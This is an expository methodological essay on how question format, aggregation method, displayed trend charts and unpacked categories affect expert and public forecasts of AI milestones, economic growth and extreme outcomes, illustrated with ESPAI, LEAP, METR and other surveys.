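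A third possible explanation is that ESPAI had no "never" box. Müller and Bostrom included one, and of their 170 respondents, 1.2% ticked it for the 10% question, 4.1% for the 50% question and 16.5% for the 90% question. ESPAI respondents could type "never" into the answer field, but they had to think of it themselves, and Adamczewski's averages suggest that hardly anyone did. The ESPAI team enters "never" as 100,000,000 years, so one such answer among roughly 850 would raise the average by more than 100,000 years. The average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI is about 1,310 years, so nobody can have answered "never" to that question. The average for a 90% chance is 457,000 years, which implies about four such answers. The two surveys differ in many ways, but the drop from 16.5% to about 0.5% on the 90% question makes it likely that some doubters in ESPAI wrote down a date they did not believe.

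Müller and Bostrom excluded respondents who answered "never" when they computed a median of 2075 for the 90% question. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers falls about 60% of the way through the dates, ordered from earliest to latest, so it would probably be later than 2075. For the 50% question, the same correction moves the median only from the middle of the list to about the 52% mark. Excluding "never" answers can therefore distort the late end of the curve considerably, but it doesn't explain ESPAI's factor of two.

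A remaining possible explanation is that the two questions bring different things to mind. "How many years until...?" presupposes that the event will happen, so respondents may picture how it comes about. "How likely is it within 10 years?" allows for the possibility that it won't, and a respondent without a settled opinion can write 0%, as at least half of the FAOL respondents did. This would fit the construction view, and it could affect every point on the curve. A survey team could test this conjecture by first asking everyone for the chance that the event ever happens, and then asking when it would happen if it does. If the gap between formats shrank, the assumption built into "how many years until" would be a likely cause.

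### A survey in which the medians agreed

The format effect is not universal. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 about AI systems that can experience the world from a point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. They randomised the format too. These are the median answers:

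| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that such systems exist in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the dates at which the curves reach 50%. They found no significant difference between the formats (p = .882).

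That test concerns the middle of the curves, and the formats disagree towards both ends. The researchers who gave dates reached a 90% chance by 2100, while those who gave probabilities reached 70%. For 2034, the dates imply a lower chance, about 18% on a straight line between the dates for 10% and 50%, compared with 25% and 30% in the other format. People who gave probabilities therefore produced a flatter curve. In ESPAI, by contrast, the people who gave probabilities had lower answers throughout.

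The late end of the fixed-probabilities curve looks unreliable because respondents in this format could not choose "never". Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the dates too early, and another of their questions supports the suspicion. When they asked the public how likely it is that AI systems will never have subjective experience, the median answer was 25%. At least half of the public therefore gave AI systems at most a 75% chance of ever having it. Those people cannot coherently name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, so the median answer for 90% should have been "never", but it was 2075. The other format's median of 60% by 2100 is compatible with a 25% chance of never.

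The difference from ESPAI in the near-term estimates is harder to explain. The two surveys asked about different subjects and used different series of years. Dreksler and colleagues began with the present, and respondents who have just given current systems a 1% chance may feel that they should give a noticeably higher number after ten years of progress. Neither survey varied the series of years independently of the question format.

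Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents to guess each group's forecasts. These guesses do not belong in the table above because they are about opinions, like LEAP's question about other panelists. Both groups tended to guess earlier dates than the actual medians. But under fixed probabilities, each group judged its own members' timeline accurately.

### Average returns and total returns

A survey of expectations about the stock market found a large gap between answers to two other formats that should be equivalent. For *Measuring Long-Run Expectations that Correlate with Investment Decisions*, Haan, Sun and colleagues (2025), economists based mostly in Berlin, recruited about 3,000 US residents online. They asked a random half for the average yearly change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next ten years, and the other half for the total change over the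 same period.

The average answer to the first question was 5.3% a year, which compounds to a rise of about 68% in ten years. The average answer to the second was a total rise of about 16%. Ignoring compound interest cannot explain the gap, because ten years at 5.3% add up to 53% even without compounding. To compare the answers, Haan and colleagues converted each person's total into a yearly rate with the formula (1 + total)^(1/10) − 1, and these rates averaged 1.4%. Financially literate people gave higher forecasts in both formats, but the gap between formats was about as large for them as for everyone else.

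The economists then checked which forecasts matched what people did. Each participant had divided an imaginary $50,000 between stocks and a safe bond for ten years before answering any questions about returns, so the wording of those questions could not have influenced the choice. Participants also received a small real payment that depended on the outcome. Among people who forecast yearly averages, those who were one standard deviation more optimistic put 4.3 percentage points more of the money into stocks, compared with 7.5 points among people who forecast totals. The totals also better predicted whether someone owned stocks in real life. The advantage of totals was smaller for men, older people and the financially literate.

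The more pessimistic format was the better guide to behaviour, even though its answers were further from the historical growth of the market. This suggests that no single format is best for every purpose. According to Haan and colleagues, a long-running survey on house prices had found the same gap, and its researchers dropped the question about totals. That may have been sensible if they wanted realistic forecasts, but the dropped question may have been more useful for learning what makes people buy houses.

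The experiment concerns members of the public and amounts of money, so it applies to AI researchers and probabilities only by analogy. Its method would transfer more easily than its result. A survey team could ask researchers to divide a budget between projects that pay off only if HLMI arrives within 20 years and projects that pay off only if it does not. The team could then check whether the researchers' dates or their probabilities are more closely related to how they divided the budget. This would not show which format is more accurate.

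### From three answers to a pooled curve

To combine the two formats, ESPAI's analysts fit a *gamma distribution* to each person's three answers. Gamma distributions are a family of curves for waiting times with two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The chance that the event happens at around time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*). With *k* = 1, the cumulative curve is the engineer's fusion curve, which rises fastest at the start. With a larger *k*, it stays low for a while and then climbs. For each respondent, the analysts choose the *k* and *θ* that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the three stated probabilities and the curve.

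The curve also gives probabilities for years that nobody mentioned. Consider a respondent who gives the median fixed-years answers for FAOL of 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve with *k* = 2 and *θ* = 94 comes within about half a percentage point of all three. It reaches 50% after 158 years, in 2181, although this respondent said nothing about any date after 2073. He may think that FAOL has a 30% chance of ever happening, but a gamma curve always approaches 100%. For the half of the sample that answered in this format, much of the published FAOL forecast is this kind of extrapolation.

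The analysts then average the curves year by year. If *F*₁, ..., *F*ₙ are the individual curves, the pooled probability for year *t* is (*F*₁(*t*) + ... + *F*ₙ(*t*))/*n*. The date at which the pooled probability reaches 50% can be far from the average of the dates at which the individual curves reach 50%.

Take two respondents with exponential curves, one with a median of 10 years and the other with a median of 100. The pooled curve is

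*F*(*t*) = 1 − ½(2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/100)),

and it reaches 50% when 2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/100) = 1, which happens at about 26 years. By then the first respondent is at 83.5% and the second at 16.5%. The mean of their medians is 55 years.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| Second respondent | 15 years | 100 years | 332 years |
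| Pooled curve | 2.9 years | 26 years | 232 years |

The pooled curve starts close to the impatient respondent's curve, which accounts for most of the early rise, and ends closer to the patient respondent's, which accounts for most of the later rise. It therefore covers a wider relative range than either respondent's curve. Its 90% date is about 80 times as far away as its 10% date, compared with 22 times for each respondent.

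Taking the median probability in each year can give a different result from averaging. If we add a third respondent with an exponential curve and a median of 40 years, that respondent's probability is the middle one in every year, so the median curve reaches 50% after 40 years. The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 31 years, and the mean of the three medians is 50 years. All three figures summarise the same people's answers, and a press release could present any of them as what experts expect.

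### Adamczewski's tests

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to find out which of these steps matter, starting with the gamma distribution. This distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot match all three of a respondent's answers, and some individual fits are very bad. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives it 99.98%. In cases like this, the least-squares method matches two of the answers and all but ignores the third, because it penalises a gap near 100% no more than an equal gap near 50%, even though the fitted odds in this example are hundreds of times too high.

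He therefore replaced the squared differences with *log loss*, which weights errors near 0 and 100% more heavily. He also tried other families of curves, including a proprietary one of his own that passes exactly through all three points. He judged that the old method fitted more than 15% of the responses extremely poorly, but the pooled curve hardly changed in any of these tests. Most of the individual fits were acceptable, and the bad ones had little effect on the average. All of these curves eventually reach 100%, so we can learn little from the tests about respondents who think the event may never happen.

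The choice between mean and median had a large effect. For every milestone examined, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. The histograms of individual probabilities show why. For full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2040 or 2060, a large majority give very low probabilities, and a minority who give high ones pull up the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. For 2500, most respondents are almost certain that FAOL will have happened, and the remaining sceptics pull down the mean. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) follows the same pattern, but without the two separate clusters.

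Adamczewski also gave the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight and merged them into one forecast for the automation of all tasks or occupations. He found that researchers who cite the survey tend to report only one of the two. Of seven articles that reported either date, six gave only HLMI and none gave only FAOL. The table compares his merged forecast with his reconstruction of the original method.

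| Data and pooling method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His version uses different data and a different pooling method from the other two, so the table does not isolate the effect of the median. Even so, its range from 20% to 80% probability spans 55 years, compared with 79 for HLMI and 792 for FAOL. Merging two conflicting questions should widen the range, so the median must be making the forecast look considerably more confident.

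Adamczewski says he chose the median because, unlike the mean, it gives the same curve whether one pools probabilities or years, but he has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. Averaging the years directly gives useless results in any case. The average wait for a 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) is 508,000 years, although the median answer is 40, because about one respondent in 200 seems to have said "never".

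Some forecasters would prefer to average answers using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme probabilities more influence. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 3.2%. If the first person lowers her answer to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric figure falls to 1.0%. This method doesn't work on the raw ESPAI answers because a single answer of 0% or 100% forces the result to the same extreme, and many respondents gave such answers. An analyst can first replace them with less extreme values, such as 1% and 99%, but the result then depends heavily on the values chosen.

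Adamczewski recommends that summaries give at least two points on the curve, for example a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and that they also show how much respondents disagree. The band around ESPAI's published curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much respondents disagree. It is narrow because the sample is large, even though the middle half of individual probabilities for 2048 runs from 1% to 60%.

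Part of that range comes from the questionnaire, because the merged forecast combines answers about tasks with answers about occupations, and dates with probabilities. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. A survey team can separate instability from disagreement by publishing the middle half for each version of the question. Any spread within one version cannot come from differences in format or definition.

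## Deciding whether to show long-run trend data

A survey team can show *trend data*, a past series as a chart or a list of figures, alongside a question that asks for a date or a probability. A question about economic growth in 2050, for example, might come with a chart of growth since 1980. Such a chart can correct false beliefs about the past, but it may also pull answers towards the numbers the team chose to show.

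### How a displayed series moves an answer

The following example uses invented numbers. A survey team asks aerospace engineers how many rockets the world will launch in 2045 and shows them a chart of launches over the past 20 years that ends at 250.

An engineer who thought the current number was 150 learns from the chart that it is 250 and raises her forecast. A colleague who already knew this still starts from the number shown and adjusts too little. This is *anchoring*, and even an irrelevant number can cause it. Someone else extends the upward trend to 2045 without asking what all those rockets would carry. The chart is also a hint about what the team considers relevant. A chart of past launches suggests that the future will resemble the past, while a chart of the falling cost of putting a kilogram into orbit suggests a boom, and both can be accurate.

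Anchoring and hints are design effects, but learning a fact is not, because it changes what the respondent knows. Extrapolation can involve both learning and a design effect. The respondent may learn the slope from the chart, but the chart may also lead her to rely on the slope more than she would on reflection.

### An experiment that separates the influences

Comparing a page with the chart to one without it would show only the chart's total effect. The team can learn more by randomly assigning the engineers to several versions of the page.

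| Version | What the page shows besides the question | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | (baseline) |
| B | "There were 250 launches last year" | With A: learning the level and anchoring on it |
| C | An unrelated number of the same size, such as 250 bridges in a city | With A: anchoring alone |
| D | The full chart | With B: extrapolation |
| E | The full chart, and a note that a computer picked it at random from ten charts | With D: the hint |

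The note in version E has to be true, so the team would need to prepare ten charts and compare only the respondents who happened to get this one.

Fuster and Zafar (2022), in *Survey Experiments on Economic Expectations*, describe a further step that is common in economics. Before showing any data, the team asks each respondent for her forecast and for her guess at the figure it is about to display. Let *x* be the true figure, *g* her guess, and *S* an indicator that equals 1 if she sees the figure and 0 if she does not. The analysts then estimate how much her forecast changes:

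change = *α* + *β* · *S* · (*x* − *g*) + *γ*₁ · *S* + *γ*₂ · (*x* − *g*).

The coefficient *β* measures learning. If the engineer who guessed 150 learns that she was off by 100 and raises her forecast for 2045 from 400 to 440, she has moved by 40, a weight of 0.4. The coefficient *γ*₁ measures how much the display changes the forecasts of people who had guessed correctly. *γ*₂ accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as when people who guess carelessly the first time give a more sensible answer the second time.

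If *γ*₁ is clearly different from zero, the display is doing more than supplying a fact. An estimate near zero does not rule this out, because anchoring pulls high forecasts down and low forecasts up, and the two movements can cancel out. Fuster and Zafar similarly warn that learning can leave the average unchanged, even when everyone moves towards the displayed figure, if people's earlier beliefs are spread evenly around it. A survey team that compares only the medians of two versions could therefore conclude that a chart had no effect when it had changed nearly everyone's answer. The team should also compare the spread of the answers.

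Asking for the guess also helps explain why a forecast stays the same. The respondent may consider the figure irrelevant, may have known it already, or may not trust it. A correct guess suggests that she already knew it.

According to Fuster and Zafar, Coibion and colleagues used an unrelated number, as in version C, in a study of inflation expectations. They told one group about population growth and found only very small effects on the group's inflation forecasts. This is some evidence against anchoring, but perhaps a weak test, since people can see that population growth is not an answer to a question about inflation, while last year's inflation rate would be a plausible one. A follow-up survey a few weeks later provides another check, because a number that people merely saw should lose its influence sooner than a fact they took seriously.

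### A randomised forecast of a recession

In *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, Roth and Wohlfart (2018) measured how much people respond to a displayed number. In the summer of 2017 they asked 1,124 Americans in full-time work how likely US output was to fall from the third quarter of that year to the fourth. The median answer was 40%, compared with 15% among professional forecasters.

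Each participant then saw one of two real professional forecasts, chosen at random. One was from the most pessimistic member of a regular panel, who put the probability of a fall in output at 35%. The other was from one of the most optimistic members, who put it at 5%. About ten minutes later, after questions on other topics, participants answered the recession question again.

On average, respondents moved about a third of the way from their first answer to the forecast they had seen. Someone who began at 40% would move to about 38% after seeing the pessimistic forecast and to about 28% after seeing the optimistic one. The two groups' final answers differed by about 10 percentage points on average, although both groups had been told accurately what a professional believed.

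Several results suggest that people were learning from the forecasts and not only repeating a number. Those who were less sure of their first answer changed it more, as did those who did not usually follow economic news. The displayed forecasts also affected answers to questions that had no numbers in them. Participants with a gloomier outlook for the economy expected their own household's finances to be worse and planned to increase their spending less. Two weeks later, 737 participants completed a follow-up survey that displayed no forecasts, and the effect on the recession probabilities was about 40% as large as before. If the forecasts had only been an anchor, the effect would probably have faded more completely, though some forgetting and fresh news would be enough to weaken it even if people had learned from them.

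Roth and Wohlfart deliberately did not include a group that saw no forecast. Receiving any forecast can make people more certain, prompt them to think about its source or make them feel that they were wrong, so a comparison with an uninformed group would mix these side effects with the effect of the number itself. Comparing groups that saw different forecasts avoids this problem. The same applies to trend data, so a survey team that can afford it should compare two charts with each other as well as with no chart.

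The experiment differs from an expert survey because it showed people a forecast instead of a past series, and because the participants were members of the public, who had more to learn than specialists would. Confident people changed their views less, so specialists who consider themselves experts may be hard to influence with a chart. But on subjects where nobody has a settled opinion, such as the date of HLMI, experts may respond more like the public did.

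### Extending a growing series

A respondent trying to continue a trend may do so incorrectly, especially if the series grows by a constant percentage. Wagenaar and Sagaria reported in 1975 that when they asked participants to continue such an exponential series, 90% gave less than half of the correct value. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* gives a formula for this error. If each step multiplies the value by e^*b*, people behave as if the factor were *α*e^(*βb*), where *α* is about 1 and *β* is typically below 0.2.

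If a quantity doubles every year, a respondent with a *β* of 0.2 expects it to grow by about 15% a year. After five years it will be 32 times as large as today, but the respondent expects it to have only doubled.

Adding more years to the chart does not help, as that paper's title indicates, but inverting the series does. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that the error was considerably smaller when participants saw a decreasing series, in both tables and graphs. When the decreasing series was shown as numbers, about a quarter of participants met the statistical norm. A survey about computing could therefore show the falling price of a calculation instead of the rising number of calculations a dollar buys.

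A logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal percentage changes, might also help. It turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people seem to be good at extending. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people were asked to continue trends in scatterplots, and their extrapolations of linear trends were precise and largely unbiased. But a respondent who draws the line correctly still has to read the value from an unfamiliar axis.

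In these experiments, the formula gives the correct answer. In a survey about the real world it may not, because many things that grow exponentially for a while eventually slow down, as bacteria do when they run out of food. A respondent who forecasts less growth than the formula may be making the same error as people in the laboratory, or may have a good reason to expect a slowdown. Showing the same data as a falling series should raise the forecast if the error made it low, but not if the respondent has a considered belief that growth will slow.

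### The same data as prices or as returns

The units in which the team plots a series can influence forecasts even when the series has no clear trend. *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets* (Glaser, Iliewa and Weber, 2019) compared two common ways of showing an investment's performance. A price chart shows the investment's value as a line, for instance rising from 100 to 103 in a month. A return chart shows the percentage changes as bars, so the same month appears as a bar of 3%. A survey can likewise ask for either next month's price or next month's return.

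According to Glaser, Iliewa and Weber's 2016 draft of the paper, the two laboratory experiments had 179 and 169 participants, with an average age of 23. Every participant saw either price charts or return charts and forecast either prices or returns, which makes four combinations. Each chart covered 12 months of an artificial investment, with values a computer drew at random. Half of the investments had an average return of +1.4% a month and the other half −1.4%. For each participant, someone in each of the other three combinations saw the same data, so differences in the data could not explain differences in the forecasts.

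Asking for returns instead of prices raised the expected return by 2.4 percentage points a month in the first experiment. Showing return charts instead of price charts lowered it by 1.7 points. In the second experiment, where accurate forecasts earned more money, the effects were 1.9 and 1.0 points, although the chart effect was only borderline significant (p = .055).

The two effects largely cancel out when the chart and the question use the same units. If the effects simply add up, people who saw and forecast returns in the first experiment were only 0.7 points more optimistic than people who saw and forecast prices. On the same assumption, people who saw prices and forecast returns were 4.1 points more optimistic than people who saw returns and forecast prices. Glaser and colleagues note that the mismatched combinations produce both effects. Participants who saw price charts extrapolated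 only from the most recent months, whereas those who saw and forecast returns took the whole period into account.

One earlier study of charts found no effect, while another found that return charts made people more optimistic. Glaser and colleagues suspect the results conflict partly because those studies plotted prices and returns at different intervals, so the charts differed in more than format. Their own experiments used the same interval for both, which makes them a more convincing test, though they concern short-term forecasts of random numbers.

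Experience did little to reduce the effect of question wording. In a third experiment, 212 German finance professionals, with an average of 23 years in the industry, forecast the DAX stock index one month ahead, working in their usual surroundings with their usual sources of information. Those who forecast returns were 1.1 points a month more optimistic than those who forecast the level of the index. This experiment did not vary the charts, so it cannot show whether professionals are equally sensitive to them. In the laboratory, both question wording and charts had smaller effects on people who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, while advanced numeracy made no significant difference.

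This suggests that a survey about economic growth should use the same units in the chart and the question. A chart of total output, which rises almost every year, may not suit a question about the growth rate. In Haan and colleagues' comparison of average and total returns, the question about a rate also produced the more optimistic answers.

### Trend data in a survey on the economic effects of AI

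*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the study of economists that used LEAP-like scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and most expert participants earned $100 an hour.

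All participants received historical data with the forecasting questions. For economic growth, they saw a graph of past US growth rates, each averaged over five years, with 2.4% as the latest value. The graph and the question therefore used the same units. The instructions also explained how to calculate an average growth rate, using real growth figures of 2.5% and 2.9%.

Participants first forecast growth in general and then on the assumption that AI progress turns out to be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These are the median forecasts of yearly growth:

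| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The general forecasts for the near future are almost identical to the latest value on the graph. Rapid AI progress adds about one percentage point to the economists' forecasts and up to 2.3 points to those of the AI experts. Even 3.5% is below the average of 4.06% that the United States achieved from 1951 to 1973. Some writers have considered growth of around 30% a year possible with advanced AI, and no group's median comes anywhere near that. (The median hides some respondents who expect much more, and percentile questions about extremes bring them out better.)

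It is tempting to conclude that the graph held the forecasts down. However, the same economists moved far from the latest known value on other questions:

| Quantity | Latest value | 2030 | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 10.1% | 40.0% | 62.0% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 15.0% |

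The economists expected AI-assisted work to become twelve times as common by 2050, so showing a recent value was not enough to keep their forecasts close to it. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to continue its two-decade decline. Their forecasts stayed near the latest value where the past was stable and departed from it where they expected change. This rules out a strong anchoring effect on every answer, but not a moderate one.

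### Why closeness to the trend does not prove anchoring

Economists know roughly how fast the American economy grows, and would probably have given a similar figure without a graph. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These reasons are about the economy rather than the graph, though people can sometimes settle on a number first and find good arguments for it afterwards.

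Comparing the results with official forecasts makes anchoring harder to identify. Karger and colleagues list nine other forecasts for 2025–2029 from government agencies, banks and similar bodies, and eight of them lie between 1.9% and 2.1%. The economists' 2.5% is higher. They may have started with an official forecast of about 2% and added half a point for AI, or started with the 2.4% on the graph and added almost nothing. If the graph did act as an anchor, it could have made their forecasts higher than they would otherwise have been.

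The close agreement between the groups is more suggestive of an effect from the graph. The public's median for 2025–2029 is within 0.1 points of the median in each of the other groups. In Roth and Wohlfart's experiment, before participants saw any forecast, the public's median probability of a recession was 25 points higher than that of professionals. The graph may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because it gave everyone the same starting point. But the studies asked about different quantities, and Karger and colleagues paid people to spend hours on their answers. Even if the graph produced the agreement, the reason may be that the public learned a relevant fact from it.

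The answers about labour productivity, the value produced per hour of work, contain another clue. The economists expected it to grow by 2.0% a year until 2030 if AI progress is slow, 2.5% if it is moderate and 3.2% if it is rapid. On average they gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The weighted average is

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.5% + 0.140 × 3.2% ≈ 2.4%.

Their general forecast, however, was only 2.0%, close to the latest value of 1.94%. For 2050, the weighted average is about 2.8% and the general forecast is 2.5%. The calculation is rough because it combines group medians with average probabilities, and such figures need not agree even if every individual's forecasts are coherent. Still, it suggests that people forecast closer to the historical rate when they are not thinking about a particular scenario. The graph may have caused this, or respondents may have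 thought mainly of a normal future when they made their general forecast, which they might have done without any data on the page.

Everyone in the survey received historical data, so the published results fit both explanations, and only random assignment could distinguish between them. If the median growth forecast without a graph were also 2.5%, the graph would have had little effect on the typical answer, but a median of 3.5% would mean the graph had lowered that answer by one percentage point.

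### Showing other people's forecasts

The same questionnaire also showed participants other experts' opinions, in the form of preliminary results from LEAP, when they assigned probabilities to the three AI scenarios. The average LEAP expert had expected 29.8% of panelists to choose slow progress as the best description of 2030, 47.9% moderate progress and 22.3% rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues instead asked how likely each scenario was to be the most common choice among a panel of experts. The economists' scenario figures are therefore probabilities, whereas LEAP's are predicted shares of the vote. Even a participant who trusted LEAP completely should not have copied its numbers. If she were certain that the panel would split 30%, 48% and 22%, she should have given moderate progress a 100% chance of being the most common choice.

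The economists' average probability for moderate progress was 47.4%, half a point from the displayed 47.9%. For the other two scenarios, their averages differed from the displayed figures by more than eight points. Some participants may have copied the figure for moderate progress, or the match may be a coincidence. A team that wants independent opinions can prevent such copying by showing these results only after participants have first answered.

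### Choosing the window

A team that shows a trend also has to decide what year it starts. A chart of deaths in war that starts in 1946 leaves out both world wars, and a growth chart that starts in 1980 leaves out the boom of the 1950s and 1960s. The choice has an even larger effect on series that grow exponentially.

METR, a research organisation, measures AI progress by the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete half the time. It expresses this length as the time a skilled person would need. The table in its *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 gives 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by the company Anthropic. How quickly time horizons have been doubling depends on which models METR includes. With a doubling time of *d* days, the time horizon a year later would be 320 × 2^(365/*d*) minutes:

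| Models included | Doubling time | Time horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

All three rows come from the same measurements, but the forecast for the shortest window is almost five times the forecast for the longest. The long window includes more models, so a few unusual ones matter less. The short window is the better guide if progress sped up around 2024 and the faster pace continues. Survey designers who show only one of these trends have already decided for respondents which window to rely on.

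The window might influence real respondents less than the table suggests. Someone who makes the laboratory error, with a *β* of 0.2, would extend the trend since 2019 to about 7 hours and the trend since 2024 to about 9. They would underestimate both trends so much that the difference between them almost disappears. AI researchers have more experience with exponential growth than most people and may already know METR's trend, so the size of the effect among them is uncertain.

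Past values can also change. In one of their questions on participants' knowledge of AI, Karger and colleagues gave the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR's figure as of August 2025. METR's January 2026 table lists the same model at 3 hours and 34 minutes. In March 2026, METR made a further correction that lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Claude Opus 4.5 and the doubling times stayed the same, the extrapolations would fall to about 15 hours for the longest window and 74 hours for the shortest. The choice of window makes a much larger difference, but respondents in different survey rounds would still see different past values. A survey team should therefore keep a copy of the exact chart it used.

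METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. All three extrapolations in the table exceed that limit, so those tasks could not show which was right. A future chart could also level off because the test lacks sufficiently long tasks, and respondents may mistake this for a slowdown in AI and extrapolate from the plateau.

The choice is even harder for a question about HLMI, which has no past series. The team would have to show something related, such as time horizons or the price of computing, and respondents would have to judge how it relates to machines doing every task. The choice of series would then be a strong hint. The team could weaken that hint by showing several series, or by randomly assigning one to each respondent and publishing the results for each series separately.

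Asking for a forecast before and after respondents see the trend chart would record their original opinions and show how far the data moved them. Some people will stick to their first answer to appear consistent, which would make the chart seem less influential than it is. To measure this effect, the survey team can show the chart to a random half of the sample from the start and compare their answers with the other half's second answers.

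## Asking about extreme outcomes

Charts of past values don't include human extinction or an economy that doubles every two years, so a survey team that wants forecasts of such events has to name them in a *tail question*, a question about extreme outcomes. Naming an outcome can raise its reported probability, because respondents who had never considered it must now give a number. Someone who believes the probability is 1% can overshoot by 99 percentage points but undershoot by only one, so careless answers about unlikely outcomes raise the average even if the wording is neutral.

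### Descriptions and their parts

People tend to overlook possibilities that a question leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked participants how often various problems keep a car from starting. Those who saw a full list put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a list without several of the main causes. They should have put 46.8% in that category to account for the missing causes, but they put 14.0% there.

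The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a *support*, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that *A* happens rather than *B* is

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

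If "the dam fails" has a support of 1 and "the dam holds" has 9, the judged probability of failure is 10%. *Unpacking* means replacing a description with a list of its parts, such as failure through flooding, an earthquake or poor construction. According to the theory, the parts together have at least as much support as the original description. If the three parts have support of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, the total is 1.5 and the judged probability of failure rises to 1.5/10.5, or about 14%.

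Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely various causes were for a randomly chosen death. On average, the students gave natural causes 58%, but they gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, which add up to 73%.

The same formula predicts that unpacking the alternative to an outcome into specific possibilities lowers the probability respondents give that outcome. A question about extinction names only extinction and groups together all the ways of avoiding it without naming them. If the question also mentioned a ban on dangerous systems, a technical plateau and successful control, respondents should give extinction a lower probability.

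Long lists of risks can produce very high totals. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over several rounds. They gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, if the 18 risks were independent, but it could be little more than 10% if they all described the same few disasters. The study's examples of a catastrophe are a million deaths and a financial loss of over $100 billion, and the second is much easier to reach. The list illustrates how unpacking could inflate a total, but it does not show that it did. To find out, a team could ask a random group for the chance of any AI catastrophe in the same period and compare the answer with the total from a list of risks that do not overlap.

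### The pull towards equal shares

Categories can also shift an answer even when they don't remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people who have to divide 100% among several categories start by giving each an equal share, then adjust too little towards what they believe. Their answers therefore depend on which categories they are given, an effect called partition dependence. LEAP's choice of scenarios may also have caused this effect.

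With four categories, the pull is towards 25% for each. If the team splits the top category in two, the pull is towards 20% for each of the five categories, and therefore towards 40% for the range the top category used to cover.

A simple formula for this is *r* = (1 − *λ*)*b* + *λ*/*n*, where *r* is the reported probability, *λ* the strength of the pull, *b* the respondent's belief and *n* the number of categories. The table shows an invented economist's forecast of yearly growth in the late 2040s, with *λ* = 0.2.

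| Yearly growth | Belief | Reported, four categories | Reported, five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 14% | 16.2% | 15.2% |
| 1% to 3% | 60% | 53% | 52% |
| 3% to 5% | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| Above 5% | 6% | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| – of which 5% to 15% | 5% | – | 8% |
| – of which above 15% | 1% | – | 4.8% |

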